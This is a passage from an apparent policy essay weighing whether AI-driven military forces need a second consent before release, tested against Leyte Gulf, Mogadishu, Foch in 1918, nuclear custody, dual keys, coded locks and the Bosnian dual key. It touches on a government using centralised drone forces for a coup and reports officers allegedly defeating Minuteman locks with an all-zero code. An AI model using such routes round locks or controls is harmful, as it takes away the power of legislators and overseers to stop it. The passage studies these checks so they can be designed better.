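The Philippines offer a rough comparison. *Held to a Higher Standard*, a study of Kimmel's downfall, points out that General Douglas MacArthur suffered a similar surprise defeat there nine hours after Pearl Harbor. MacArthur knew about Hawaii by then, and he commanded all the bombers, fighters and airfields he lost.

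### Leyte Gulf, 1944

In October 1944, American troops landed on the Philippine island of Leyte. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet carried and protected them, and Kinkaid answered to General Douglas MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast carriers and the newest battleships, supported the landing from farther out, and Halsey answered to Admiral Chester Nimitz in Hawaii. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had split the Pacific between MacArthur and Nimitz in 1942, so no one closer than Washington had authority over both fleets.

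Subliblog's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf* (2019) explains that MacArthur and Kinkaid believed Halsey's first duty was to protect the invasion, while Nimitz had told him that destroying the enemy fleet was his "primary task" whenever he had the chance. On 24 October Halsey's aircraft attacked a force of Japanese battleships and cruisers heading for San Bernardino Strait, north of the beaches. His scouts then found Japanese carriers farther north. The carriers had few aircraft left, and Japan had sent them as bait. Halsey took his whole force after them.

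Earlier that day Halsey had sent his own commanders a plan for a separate force of battleships, Task Force 34, which could have guarded the strait. Kinkaid's staff picked up the message and thought the force already existed and would stay behind. But Halsey had not formed it, and nobody was watching the strait.

The Japanese battleships came through in the night. At dawn on 25 October, off the island of Samar, they met a group of six small escort carriers and seven escorting warships from Kinkaid's fleet. Kinkaid called for help, but messages between the two fleets went through a relay station more than a thousand miles away, and some took hours. The small ships fought so hard that the Japanese admiral, Takeo Kurita, turned back. By the end of the day the group had lost two carriers, one of them to a suicide aircraft, and three of the escorting warships. About a thousand Americans had died.

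The Navy never held a court of inquiry. Halsey, who had an obvious interest in doing so, later blamed the command structure and wrote that the Navy must never again risk "a divided command in the same area" (quoted in Citizendium's *Battle of Leyte Gulf*). Vice Admiral Willis Lee, who would have led Task Force 34, and Gerald Bogan, who led one of the carrier groups, tried to warn Halsey's staff, who dismissed them. Lee was willing to guard the strait even without air cover. Naval Gazing (2020), a naval history blog, calls Halsey's decision puzzling and says the divided command made its consequences much worse.

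That seems a fair division of the blame. Halsey had undivided command of the ships that could have guarded the strait, and he took them away. The split meant that Kinkaid did not know they had gone, and that no one above both men was close enough to notice the misunderstanding and correct it. The United States still won the battle, and later the Pacific war, with MacArthur and Nimitz commanding separately to the end.

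### The air war over North Vietnam

From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp ran it from Hawaii through separate Air Force and Navy headquarters. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, controlled strikes in the area just north of the border, and Strategic Air Command, whose main mission was nuclear war, kept control of the B-52 bombers. To keep the services from interfering with each other, planners divided North Vietnam into areas called route packages and assigned most of them to either the Air Force or the Navy.

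No single order went missing, as one had at Leyte, but critics complained that nobody below Sharp could send every available aircraft to the day's most important targets. If cloud covered the Air Force's areas, its pilots could not simply move to the Navy's. General William Momyer, who led the Air Force's part of the campaign from Saigon, argued for years afterwards that one airman should have controlled all of it.

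The harm done by this division of command is hard to measure. The United States lost more than nine hundred aircraft over North Vietnam during Rolling Thunder, but most fell to guns and missiles that a single air commander would also have faced. The Senate subcommittee that held the best-known official inquiry, in August 1967 under John Stennis, blamed civilian leaders. President Johnson and a few advisers approved targets over lunch at the White House, and the senators thought these leaders had held back the important targets against military advice.

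Johnson was the commander in chief, so when he rejected a target at those lunches, the refusal came down a single chain of command. Unity of command did not protect the pilots from it. Officers still resent the lunches, and an opponent of shared authorization may cite them as proof of what outside approval does to a war, but they are evidence against having anyone far from the battle approve individual targets, whether a legislator or a president.

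In 1972 the United States bombed North Vietnam again in the Linebacker campaign. The route packages still divided command, yet historians generally judge Linebacker more effective than Rolling Thunder. Washington had relaxed its limits on targets, the aircraft had laser-guided bombs, and North Vietnam was fighting a conventional offensive that needed fuel and supplies. Divided command may have made Rolling Thunder less effective, but these other factors apparently mattered more.

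### From the Iran rescue to the Goldwater-Nichols Act

For more than 150 years the Army and the Navy had separate chains of command and seldom needed to work together, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eisenhower and the Eight Warlords* (2017). The Second World War changed that, and the United States began to put forces from several services under unified commands, but in practice each service kept strong control over its own units.

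In April 1980 a force from all four services flew into the Iranian desert to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Marines flew most of the helicopters, which belonged to the Navy. Air Force crews flew the transport planes, and Army commandos were to free the hostages. Eight helicopters set out, but only five were fit to continue. The plan needed six, so the mission's leaders called it off with President Carter's approval. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport plane, and eight men died.

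A group of senior officers under Admiral James Holloway reviewed the mission for the Joint Chiefs. They criticised the lack of a full rehearsal and the decision to assemble a force for this one task instead of using a standing headquarters. They also found that some command relationships below the overall commander were unclear, but did not conclude that confused command caused the failure. Dust, mechanical trouble and too few spare helicopters contributed more, and the order to stop came through without difficulty.

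Reformers nevertheless used the rescue as one of their main pieces of evidence. General David Jones, who chaired the Joint Chiefs when it failed, called for changes to that body in 1982, while he still led it. Reformers also cited the 1983 invasion of Grenada, when Army and Navy units had trouble reaching each other by radio. In 1985 the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee drew on this history in a long study, and in October 1986 President Reagan signed the Goldwater-Nichols Act.

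Under this act, the operational chain of command ran from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command. That commander gained clear authority to organise and employ all assigned forces, regardless of service. The service chiefs remained responsible for recruiting, training and equipping them. In the 1991 Gulf War one Air Force general, Charles Horner, directed the air campaign for all the services. Officers often cite the result as proof that the reform worked, though Iraq was a much weaker opponent.

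Goldwater-Nichols settled who commands American forces once they are in use, and it left the War Powers Resolution in place. Congress did not treat its own role in authorizing war as one of the faults it was correcting.

### Mogadishu, 1993

Seven years after the reform, American forces in Somalia were again working under several headquarters. A Turkish general, Çevik Bir, commanded the United Nations mission there. His deputy, Major General Thomas Montgomery, also commanded US forces in the country, but not Task Force Ranger, a special operations force sent to capture the militia leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Its commander, Major General William Garrison, reported to US Central Command in Florida.

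On 3 October Garrison's men raided a building in Mogadishu and captured the people they wanted. Militiamen then shot down two of their helicopters. The soldiers at the crash sites needed armoured vehicles, which the Malaysian and Pakistani contingents had and the Americans did not. Garrison had not told those contingents about the raid, for fear of leaks, so officers had to put together a relief column during the fighting. It reached the trapped men at about two in the morning, more than nine hours after the first helicopter came down. Eighteen Americans and several hundred Somalis died in the battle.

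Senators John Warner and Carl Levin reviewed the raid for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1995. They criticised the tangled lines of command and Defense Secretary Les Aspin's refusal to send the tanks and armoured vehicles that Montgomery had requested in September. Like Johnson's decisions about targets, Aspin's refusal came from inside the chain of command.

If Montgomery had commanded Garrison's force, he might have had a relief column waiting. But the two American lines of command did have a common superior, General Joseph Hoar at Central Command, whereas Halsey and Kinkaid had none in the Pacific. Hoar was eight thousand miles away in Florida, and at that distance having one responsible commander on paper was not enough.

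Garrison kept quiet because he thought that each additional headquarters that knew about the raid made a leak more likely. This is a problem for supporters of shared authorization, because requiring several people to consent in advance also increases the number who know. How much this matters depends on what they have to know. The nine legislators in the depot example would learn that the government wanted to release the force for use along the border, but they would not need the address of a building.

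### Foch's appointment in 1918

These American cases show what happened under divided command but not what the same forces would have done under one commander. The Western Front in 1918 comes closer to providing that comparison, because the Allies changed their command arrangements mid-campaign.

Until that spring Field Marshal Douglas Haig commanded the British armies in France and General Philippe Pétain commanded the French, and they cooperated by agreement. An Allied council had tried to create a common reserve, but the plan collapsed because neither general would give up the divisions. On 21 March the Germans attacked the British near the point where the two armies met. Haig needed to protect the Channel ports and Pétain was worried about Paris, so they had reason to fall back in different directions. The Germans could then have driven between them.

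On 26 March, at Doullens, the British and French governments gave General Ferdinand Foch the task of coordinating both armies. On 3 April they also gave him the strategic direction of operations. French reserves helped close the gap, the Germans failed to take Amiens, and from July the Allies attacked until Germany asked for an armistice.

Among these cases, Foch's appointment best supports unity of command. It addressed the danger that two commanders would stop working together under pressure, and that danger passed. It is unclear how much he contributed to the later victory, because the German army was wearing itself out and American troops were arriving in very large numbers.

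The governments also limited Foch's authority. Each national commander kept tactical control of his own army and could appeal to his government if he thought one of Foch's orders endangered it. In August Foch wanted Haig to continue an attack east of Amiens, where German resistance had stiffened. Haig refused, reminding Foch that he answered to the British government for his troops, and Foch gave way. The British attacked successfully farther north instead. The most famous example of unity of command therefore included a right of refusal, which may have saved lives that August.

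### How far the cases carry

The American examples all come from lists of failures. Military schools do not keep a similar list of cases where two commanders shared a front without incident, so nobody can tell from these examples how often divided command leads to disaster. Statistical work on coup-proofing avoids part of this problem because it compares many armies.

Unified commands have also had disasters. In 1938 Hitler made his armed forces high command responsible for "Unity of command of the armed forces in time of war", according to a translation of his directive in the U.S. Naval Institute's *German Navy Under Joint Command World War II* (1947). In December 1941 he also took personal command of the army. When Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942, its commander asked for freedom to break out. Hitler refused, and about ninety thousand men went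 into captivity that winter, of whom only a few thousand came home. The staffs below Hitler were often at odds, but the order to stay in Stalingrad was clear and came from a single commander, and it was wrong. Napoleon preferred one bad general to two good ones, but that preference can lead to disaster when nobody can overrule the bad general.

Another problem for the objection is that these cases all involve pairs of commanders who each directed forces in the same fight: Short and Kimmel, Halsey and Kinkaid, and Montgomery and Garrison. None of them was waiting for permission to use those forces. The cases are therefore evidence against the parliamentary commissioner, who shared operational command, but little evidence about the three-judge panel, which shared only authorization.

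Two of the failures could still recur under a rule about prior consent. At Pearl Harbor, the Army and the Navy each thought the other had taken a precaution. Suppose the legislators agree to release the thirty thousand robots on condition that the robots stay out of the capital. The legislators assume that the general's staff will enter the boundary in the software, and the general assumes that the committee's technical advisers checked it before the vote. A proposal should name the person who checks that the software contains the correct boundary.

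At Leyte, Kinkaid mistook a plan for an order already carried out. A general could make a similar mistake, such as treating a committee's agreement in principle as final authorization. Standard wording and a required acknowledgement would remove most of that risk and take very little time.

The refusals are closer to what a second approver would do. Johnson withheld targets, Aspin withheld armour, and Haig would not attack. An objector can fairly say that the first two refusals hurt the forces in the field, and that a second approver adds another chance of a bad refusal. But both came from inside the chain of command, so unified command would not have prevented them. They also concerned particular targets and equipment during a campaign, and a well-drafted rule would leave those decisions to the commander and the government.

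### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now applying the lesson of these cases to drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. He had earlier told Congress to expect a lower-level "sub-unified command", but this would be the twelfth combatant command, as Peniston (2026) noted in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

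Hegseth also wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under Goldwater-Nichols, the services buy equipment and train people, and the combatant commands fight. The new command would do some of both, and Hegseth spoke of fusing "procurement with operations at scale". Special Operations Command, which Congress created after the failed Iran rescue, is a precedent because it buys some of its own equipment. Each service would also set up a component command for autonomous warfare, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

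Much of this depends on Congress. Vincent (2026) explained in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new unified combatant command needs authorization by statute, and the Pentagon still has to agree with legislators on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service. There is support in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee had already written a robot-warfare command under a four-star general into its version of the annual defence bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Funding is less certain because the start-up money is supposed to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

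At the start of December 2026 the command had an approved mission and a planning team, but no permanent commander. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the new powers and 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a choice of commander. The team aims to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027.

The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, and it leaves room for dispute over who would direct them in a war. The general in charge of a region would have undivided command of the battle if the new command supplied the drones to him or her. If the new command kept control of its own drones inside that general's campaign, it would repeat the arrangement under which Strategic Air Command's bombers flew over Vietnam and Garrison's force fought in Mogadishu.

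Putting the drones under one headquarters would also make the kind of coup that the Forethought researchers described more likely. Congress could respond by writing a consent requirement into the statute that the Pentagon needs. But the Pentagon might not wait for the statute. According to the November memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

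## Checking it against nuclear weapons that needed more than one consent

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for locking an AI force until somebody else agrees, because nuclear commanders have to wait for permission that the commanders at Pearl Harbor, Leyte Gulf and Mogadishu already had. At different times the United States has kept its bombs in civilian custody, shared launch keys with Britain and fitted weapons with coded locks. Officers feared that such arrangements would make the weapons slow to use or unreliable, and in 1948 they explicitly cited unity of command in their objections.

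In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against other countries without each other's consent, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* on the history website The President and the Bomb. Britain consented in July 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, so the rule did not delay the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a month later. By early 1946 the two governments had weakened the promise to require only prior consultation, and in 1948 they cancelled it.

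### Civilian custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, to make the country's nuclear weapons and keep custody of them, which meant storing, guarding and maintaining them. The president did not need the commission's consent to move weapons to the armed forces, because he could order it to hand them over whenever he thought national defence required it. Until the commission did so, the generals could not use them.

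The armed forces wanted the bombs back almost at once. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) recounts the dispute. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the military to the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. Officers also argued that they could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, but Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain.

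In mid-1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's side of the atomic programme, stated the objection in full in a draft memorandum. "Experience has shown that unity of command is essential," he wrote. Nichols wanted a single line of authority from the president to the units that would fight. He warned that when "two masters" control one function, people may fail to act because they are confused about whose job it is. He thought unity of command had to cover the weapons themselves, because planners needed to know where the bombs were and crews needed practice with them.

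Nichols had a point about readiness. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled, and no teams competent to assemble them. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States.

Both sides put their case to Truman in a fifteen-minute meeting on 21 July 1948. An unsigned note, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), lists "unified command" among the military's chief reasons. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon and that the president had to weigh its diplomatic consequences. According to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), Army secretary Kenneth Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the atomic budget on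 weapons "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought this could hardly have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb.

Truman refused to transfer custody. He had told the meeting that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. Three days later he announced, in a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1948), that custody was a proper function of "the civil authorities". He also wrote to Defense Secretary James Forrestal that the existing system was efficient and that custody was closely tied to weapons research.

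The commission and the armed forces then worked to shorten the delay. They planned and rehearsed an emergency transfer, and soldiers learned to inspect and maintain the bombs under the commission's supervision. By 1950 one storage site had about 500 military staff and eleven commission employees. At least one commissioner came to think that civilian custody was "an empty concept".

The formal transfer took much longer. In 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman let the armed forces keep bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. Aircraft would bring the cores if he gave the order. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of complete weapons, and nine went to Guam. Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, had expected to give his views on any such request, but Truman had already decided by the time he invited Dean to the White House.

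In September 1952 Truman agreed that the military should have custody of all nuclear weapons overseas and of as many at home as readiness required. Eisenhower approved sending cores to some overseas bases and ships in 1953, and by 1959 the armed forces had custody of every weapon at their own storage sites. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up the rest in 1967. *The President and the Bomb* attributes the change partly to a greater fear of sudden war and partly to "sealed-pit" weapons, which came with the nuclear material already inside, so civilians could no longer hold back the core while soldiers kept the rest of the weapon.

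Nichols was right that it takes longer to use a weapon when another agency keeps it on another continent. But no war tested the emergency transfer, so nobody knows how much longer it would have taken. His appeal to unity of command is less convincing, since the commission could not overrule Truman or give orders to a bomber crew. A general with robots in depots could reasonably insist that soldiers store, repair and train with them, and legislators could agree to this as long as they could keep the robots locked.

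### Thor and the dual key

In 1958 Britain agreed to take sixty American Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and the United States kept ownership of the nuclear warheads. Each launch needed a British officer's key to start it and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

This dual key limited the president as civilian custody never had, because he could not fire a Thor if the British prime minister refused. American law barred the United States from simply giving its warheads away, and many people in Britain feared that Washington would start a nuclear war from their soil. The two keys addressed both problems, but they also let either government prevent the whole force from launching.

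Turning a second key added only seconds to the roughly fifteen minutes crews needed to prepare and fuel a Thor. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews had 59 of the 60 missiles ready to fire. The force could be kept ready under a dual key, but the crisis did not show how quickly the two governments would have agreed to use it. Britain retired the missiles in 1963.

### Coded locks

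A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that blocks detonation until someone enters the right code. Members of Congress began to press for such locks after touring NATO bases in late 1960. There they found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American units held.

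The locks are meant to stop a thief, an ally or a local commander from using a weapon without a code from higher authority. They matter most when a host government loses control of its own forces. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities arrested the commander of Incirlik air base, where analysts believed the United States was storing about fifty nuclear bombs. Anyone who had seized the bombs would still have needed the codes to use them.

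Officers feared that the locks would fail, or that an enemy would destroy a headquarters before it could send the codes. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because radio contact with a submerged submarine is unreliable. Nobody has tested these fears in a nuclear war. But locks keep weapons readier than civilian custody did, because a locked weapon can sit beside the aircraft that will carry it. The robots in the depot example could likewise wait near the border, and the legislators would only have to send a code.

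American air defence used a cruder form of second consent. In the late 1960s part-time National Guard soldiers manned more than half the active air defence units in the continental United States, and some operated Nike Hercules missiles with nuclear warheads. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) explains that the Guard crews could not legally have custody of the warheads, so a separate federal detachment at each site controlled the plug that armed them. These missiles had to be ready to fire at approaching bombers within minutes. Two groups could share control of such a weapon because they were at the same site and answered to the same air defence plan, neither of which would be true of a committee of legislators.

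The most awkward evidence about locks concerns the Minuteman, a U.S. missile kept in underground silos. Its lock, a related type, blocked the launch rather than the detonation. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had defeated this lock by setting the code to eight zeros. According to Blair, the crews' checklist included making sure the dials showed only zeros, and this continued until 1977. Robert McNamara, who had promoted the locks as defense secretary, told Blair that he had known nothing about it.

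The Air Force denied this in a written answer to Congress, which *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public record does not settle the dispute. If Blair was right, officers who distrusted the lock made it ineffective and left civilian leaders believing that it worked.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has called a more general form of this problem the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict a force, the more reason its members have to get around the restriction, and the leaders may never find out. A law that requires a lock on AI forces should therefore let someone outside those forces check that the lock works and that its code is secret.

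### The two-person rule

The two-person rule prevents anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against an officer who is careless, deranged or disloyal. The second officer confirms that the order is genuine but has no authority to decide whether it is wise.

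A Minuteman squadron also has a threshold rule. It has five launch centres, and two of them must send the launch command for the missiles to fire promptly. If only one sends it, a timer starts, and the missiles fire when it runs out unless another centre cancels the launch. A single surviving centre can therefore still launch the missiles if an enemy has destroyed the other four.

A law could use a similar timer for the general who cannot reach two legislators, releasing the robots after a fixed delay if nobody on the committee objects. But a head of government planning a coup could arrest the legislators or cut off their phones, then wait out the delay. The rule is safer in a missile squadron, where the crews in the other centres can see that someone has sent a launch command.

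### Who can stop a president's order

Custody, coded locks and the two-person rule all prevent people below the president from using a nuclear weapon, but none of them limits the president. According to *The President and the Bomb*, the National Security Council adopted a policy in September 1948 that left the decision to the president, and no statute has ever assigned that decision to anyone. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* points out that Pentagon reports from 2013 and 2024 both described the president's authority as "sole".

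The president would normally consult advisers before ordering a launch but does not have to. He need not get approval from the defense secretary or Congress, or even inform them, according to the Office of Sen. Markey's *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control* (2025). Nobody has a legal veto, so the only remaining check is that officers might refuse to carry out the order.

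In November 2017, after President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", senators asked three witnesses how such a refusal would work. According to the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), no foreign affairs committee in either chamber had met on the subject since 1976. Robert Kehler, a retired Air Force general and former head of US Strategic Command, said that the military must refuse an illegal order. A nuclear strike, like any other, must be necessary and proportionate and must distinguish military targets from civilians.

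Kehler said that if he had doubts, he would have told the president, "I am not ready to proceed." When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler admitted that he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the president could ask the defense secretary to repeat the order. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace the commander or the secretary, though McKeon thought this would cause a constitutional crisis.

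Feaver, the third witness, distinguished between two kinds of emergency. If the military wakes the president to report incoming missiles, the president has minutes to decide, and Feaver expected officers to obey the decision. If the president wakes the military because he is angry and wants a strike, he needs the cooperation of many people, who would ask why. That need for cooperation offers some reassurance about nuclear weapons, but less about robots that a head of government could activate alone.

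Senior officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to consult him before carrying out orders from President Nixon. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) treats the story as plausible but second-hand. It also describes how House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 8 January 2021 because she feared President Trump might use nuclear weapons recklessly. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had any legal power to block a launch.

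These episodes should trouble people who care about unity of command, because officers had to guess whose instructions counted, the confusion Nichols had warned about. Senator Marco Rubio, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee, made a related complaint in 2017, when he said the country could not have "bunker lawyers" disobeying any order they disliked. If a second consent were formally required, officers would at least know in advance whose approval an order needs.

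### Proposals to require a second consent

Congress has considered the idea for decades. Whitlark (2019), who urges caution about legislating, recalls that Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to bar a president from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who have also sponsored a ban on letting AI make launch decisions, revived the approach. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2017* (2017) would require a declaration of war from Congress before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but would still let the president retaliate alone.

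Five days after the hearing, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed a faster check in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. The defense secretary would certify that an order for nuclear first use came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. They argued that this would strengthen the president's command as well as limit it, because officers would have less reason to doubt a certified order and clear legal grounds to refuse an uncertified one. The certifications would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to send a false order.

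Opponents object that getting a second consent would take too long, and this objection is strong for retaliation. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, which leaves no time to convene Congress, as Senator Benjamin Cardin told the hearing. But Markey and Lieu would not require a second consent for retaliation, and neither would Betts and Waxman. The objection is much weaker against requiring one for first use, because the president usually chooses when to strike first.

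The argument from deterrence is harder to answer. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and all three witnesses told Rubio that keeping enemies guessing still helps. An enemy considering a chemical attack might worry less if the president could not respond with nuclear weapons until Congress had declared war. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, also warned that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis" in the forces. His evidence was that some earlier lapses in discipline had followed mixed messages about whether the nuclear mission mattered. Those lapses were a problem of morale, so they are weak evidence of what requiring a second signature would do.

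Certification by the defense secretary would weaken deterrence less, because the president chooses the secretary and can usually reach him quickly. It is also a weaker check, because the president could dismiss a secretary who refused. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* describes an alternative in which officials in the presidential line of succession would give the second approval. The president cannot fire them for refusing, and the government already has to be able to reach them in case he dies.

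McKeon and Feaver doubted that Congress should require another official's signature. McKeon thought it would dilute the president's authority as commander in chief, and Feaver said that such proposals raise constitutional questions. John Yoo, a law professor who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, rejects the comparison with launch officers. He said in Fox News' *Iran refuses zero enrichment as nuclear tensions escalate* that the framers did not intend the president and Congress to turn their keys together before the country could use force.

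Yet McKeon also told the senators that a president would need Congress's authorization before starting a war with North Korea. His two answers are consistent if Congress authorizes the war and the president directs it. On that view, it would be easier to require a legislature's consent for releasing an AI force than for using a particular weapon once a war had begun.

The war with Iran made the debate urgent again. In April, Peters (2026), a Democratic congressman, argued in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* for his bill, which would require the defense secretary to certify that an order for a nuclear first strike was valid and legal. He accepted that speed and restraint were in real tension, and his bill makes an exception for launching on warning of an attack. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*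 that Trump showed psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear strike.

Meanwhile, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, one of the Pentagon's most senior civilian officials, had told the Senate that the Pentagon was "increasing options available to the President" for a nuclear crisis. On 1 November, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. Congress has not enacted any of the bills, so the president still needs no one's consent to order one.

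### Differences between nuclear weapons and AI forces

Most of the nuclear proposals exempt retaliation, and a rule for AI forces could similarly exempt repelling an invasion. But the exception is easier to abuse with AI forces. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a government can stage a border incident or describe a protest as an armed uprising. Even for nuclear weapons, Kehler conceded that nobody had precisely defined what early warning would make an attack "imminent".

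First use is also extremely rare. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war on two days, both in August 1945. A second approver could serve for decades without receiving a request, so the rule would burden commanders very little in ordinary times. AI forces may fight every day. If a rule required consent for each mission, commanders would constantly have reasons to find ways around it, so each consent would have to cover a whole campaign.

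The size of the arsenal also matters. Civilians could look after thirteen bombs at a few sites, but by January 1961 the United States had more than 18,000, and the military had custody of about nine-tenths of them. Drones are far cheaper and easier to make than nuclear weapons. A government that could not unlock its official force might buy another or replace the software. Putting an elaborate lock in every cheap drone could also be impractical. A single lock on the network that activates them would cost less, but anyone who stole its code could release the whole force, and a fault could disable all of it.

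On the other hand, one unauthorized nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe, while one stolen drone could not overthrow a government. A rule for AI forces can therefore exempt small numbers of robots. The general might be free to use two hundred robots for patrols and rescues but need the committee's consent to activate more. The limit would have to apply to the total number active at once, or a plotter could release the entire force two hundred at a time.

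## Checking it against Bosnia and Kosovo, where allies shared the decision to strike

Bosnia shows how shared consent works during a war, which the nuclear arrangements cannot show because no government has ever fired a nuclear weapon under a dual key. The United Nations and NATO operated a dual key in Bosnia for two years while UN soldiers were under fire, and many of the officials involved blame it for helping to cause a massacre. This is the strongest historical evidence that opponents of shared authorization have. The troops had asked for help, the aircraft were in the air, and the pilots were waiting for consent, whereas at Pearl Harbor and Leyte Gulf commanders misunderstood each other.

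### How the Bosnian dual key worked

War broke out in Bosnia in 1992 as Yugoslavia fell apart. Bosnian Serb forces drove Muslims out of much of the country, and the UN sent lightly armed peacekeepers to protect aid deliveries. In 1993 the Security Council declared six besieged places "safe areas", including the eastern town of Srebrenica. It also allowed UN member states to use air power to support the peacekeepers, "subject to close coordination" with the UN secretary-general and his force. The resolution did not specify who would make the final decision on using air power.

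NATO and the UN settled that in August 1993. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the record of a conference of former officials and officers in The Hague, describes the arrangement. NATO's key belonged to the North Atlantic Council, in which every member government must agree, and below it to the American admiral who commanded NATO's southern forces. The UN's key belonged to Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who kept the first use of air strikes for himself, and below him to the French general who commanded the UN force. Either commander could block an attack. American officials had tried to keep Boutros-Ghali from getting a veto, and one complained that the veto "snuck in" to a NATO statement.

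The rules covered two kinds of attack. Close air support protects troops under fire by hitting whatever is firing at them. Air strikes punish or coerce an enemy and may hit targets far from any peacekeeper. UN generals wanted close air support to come quickly, but they mostly dreaded air strikes because the Serbs could take revenge on their soldiers.

A request for close air support went from the unit under attack through UN headquarters in Bosnia to Zagreb, in Croatia, and at first also to New York. General Francis Briquemont, the Belgian who commanded UN troops in Bosnia in 1993, found in exercises that an answer took four to six hours, even with aircraft already overhead. His superior, General Jean Cot, thought it unacceptable for somebody in New York to decide on the safety of his units. In early 1994 Boutros-Ghali let his civilian representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, approve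 close air support. That March, French troops near Bihać came under fire and requested air support, but by the time Akashi agreed, hours later, the Serb guns had moved.

Briquemont, the commander on the ground, also threatened to go home if any NATO aircraft fired over Bosnia without his permission. He did not want American airmen starting a separate war around his soldiers. Unity of command was therefore an argument both for and against giving the UN a key. If NATO alone had controlled the aircraft, Bosnia would still have had two commanders, and the one with troops in danger would have had no say in the bombing.

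### Ultimatums and hostages

The system worked fairly well the first time NATO threatened air strikes. After a shell hit a Sarajevo market in February 1994, Boutros-Ghali agreed at once to ask NATO for an ultimatum, and NATO gave the Serbs ten days to pull their heavy weapons back from the city. They began to do so just before the deadline.

Two months later the Serbs attacked Goražde, another safe area, and seized about 150 UN personnel when the UN called in close air support. In May 1995 they took back heavy weapons the UN had been guarding around Sarajevo, and Akashi authorized air strikes. This time the Serbs seized more than 400 hostages and handcuffed some to possible targets.

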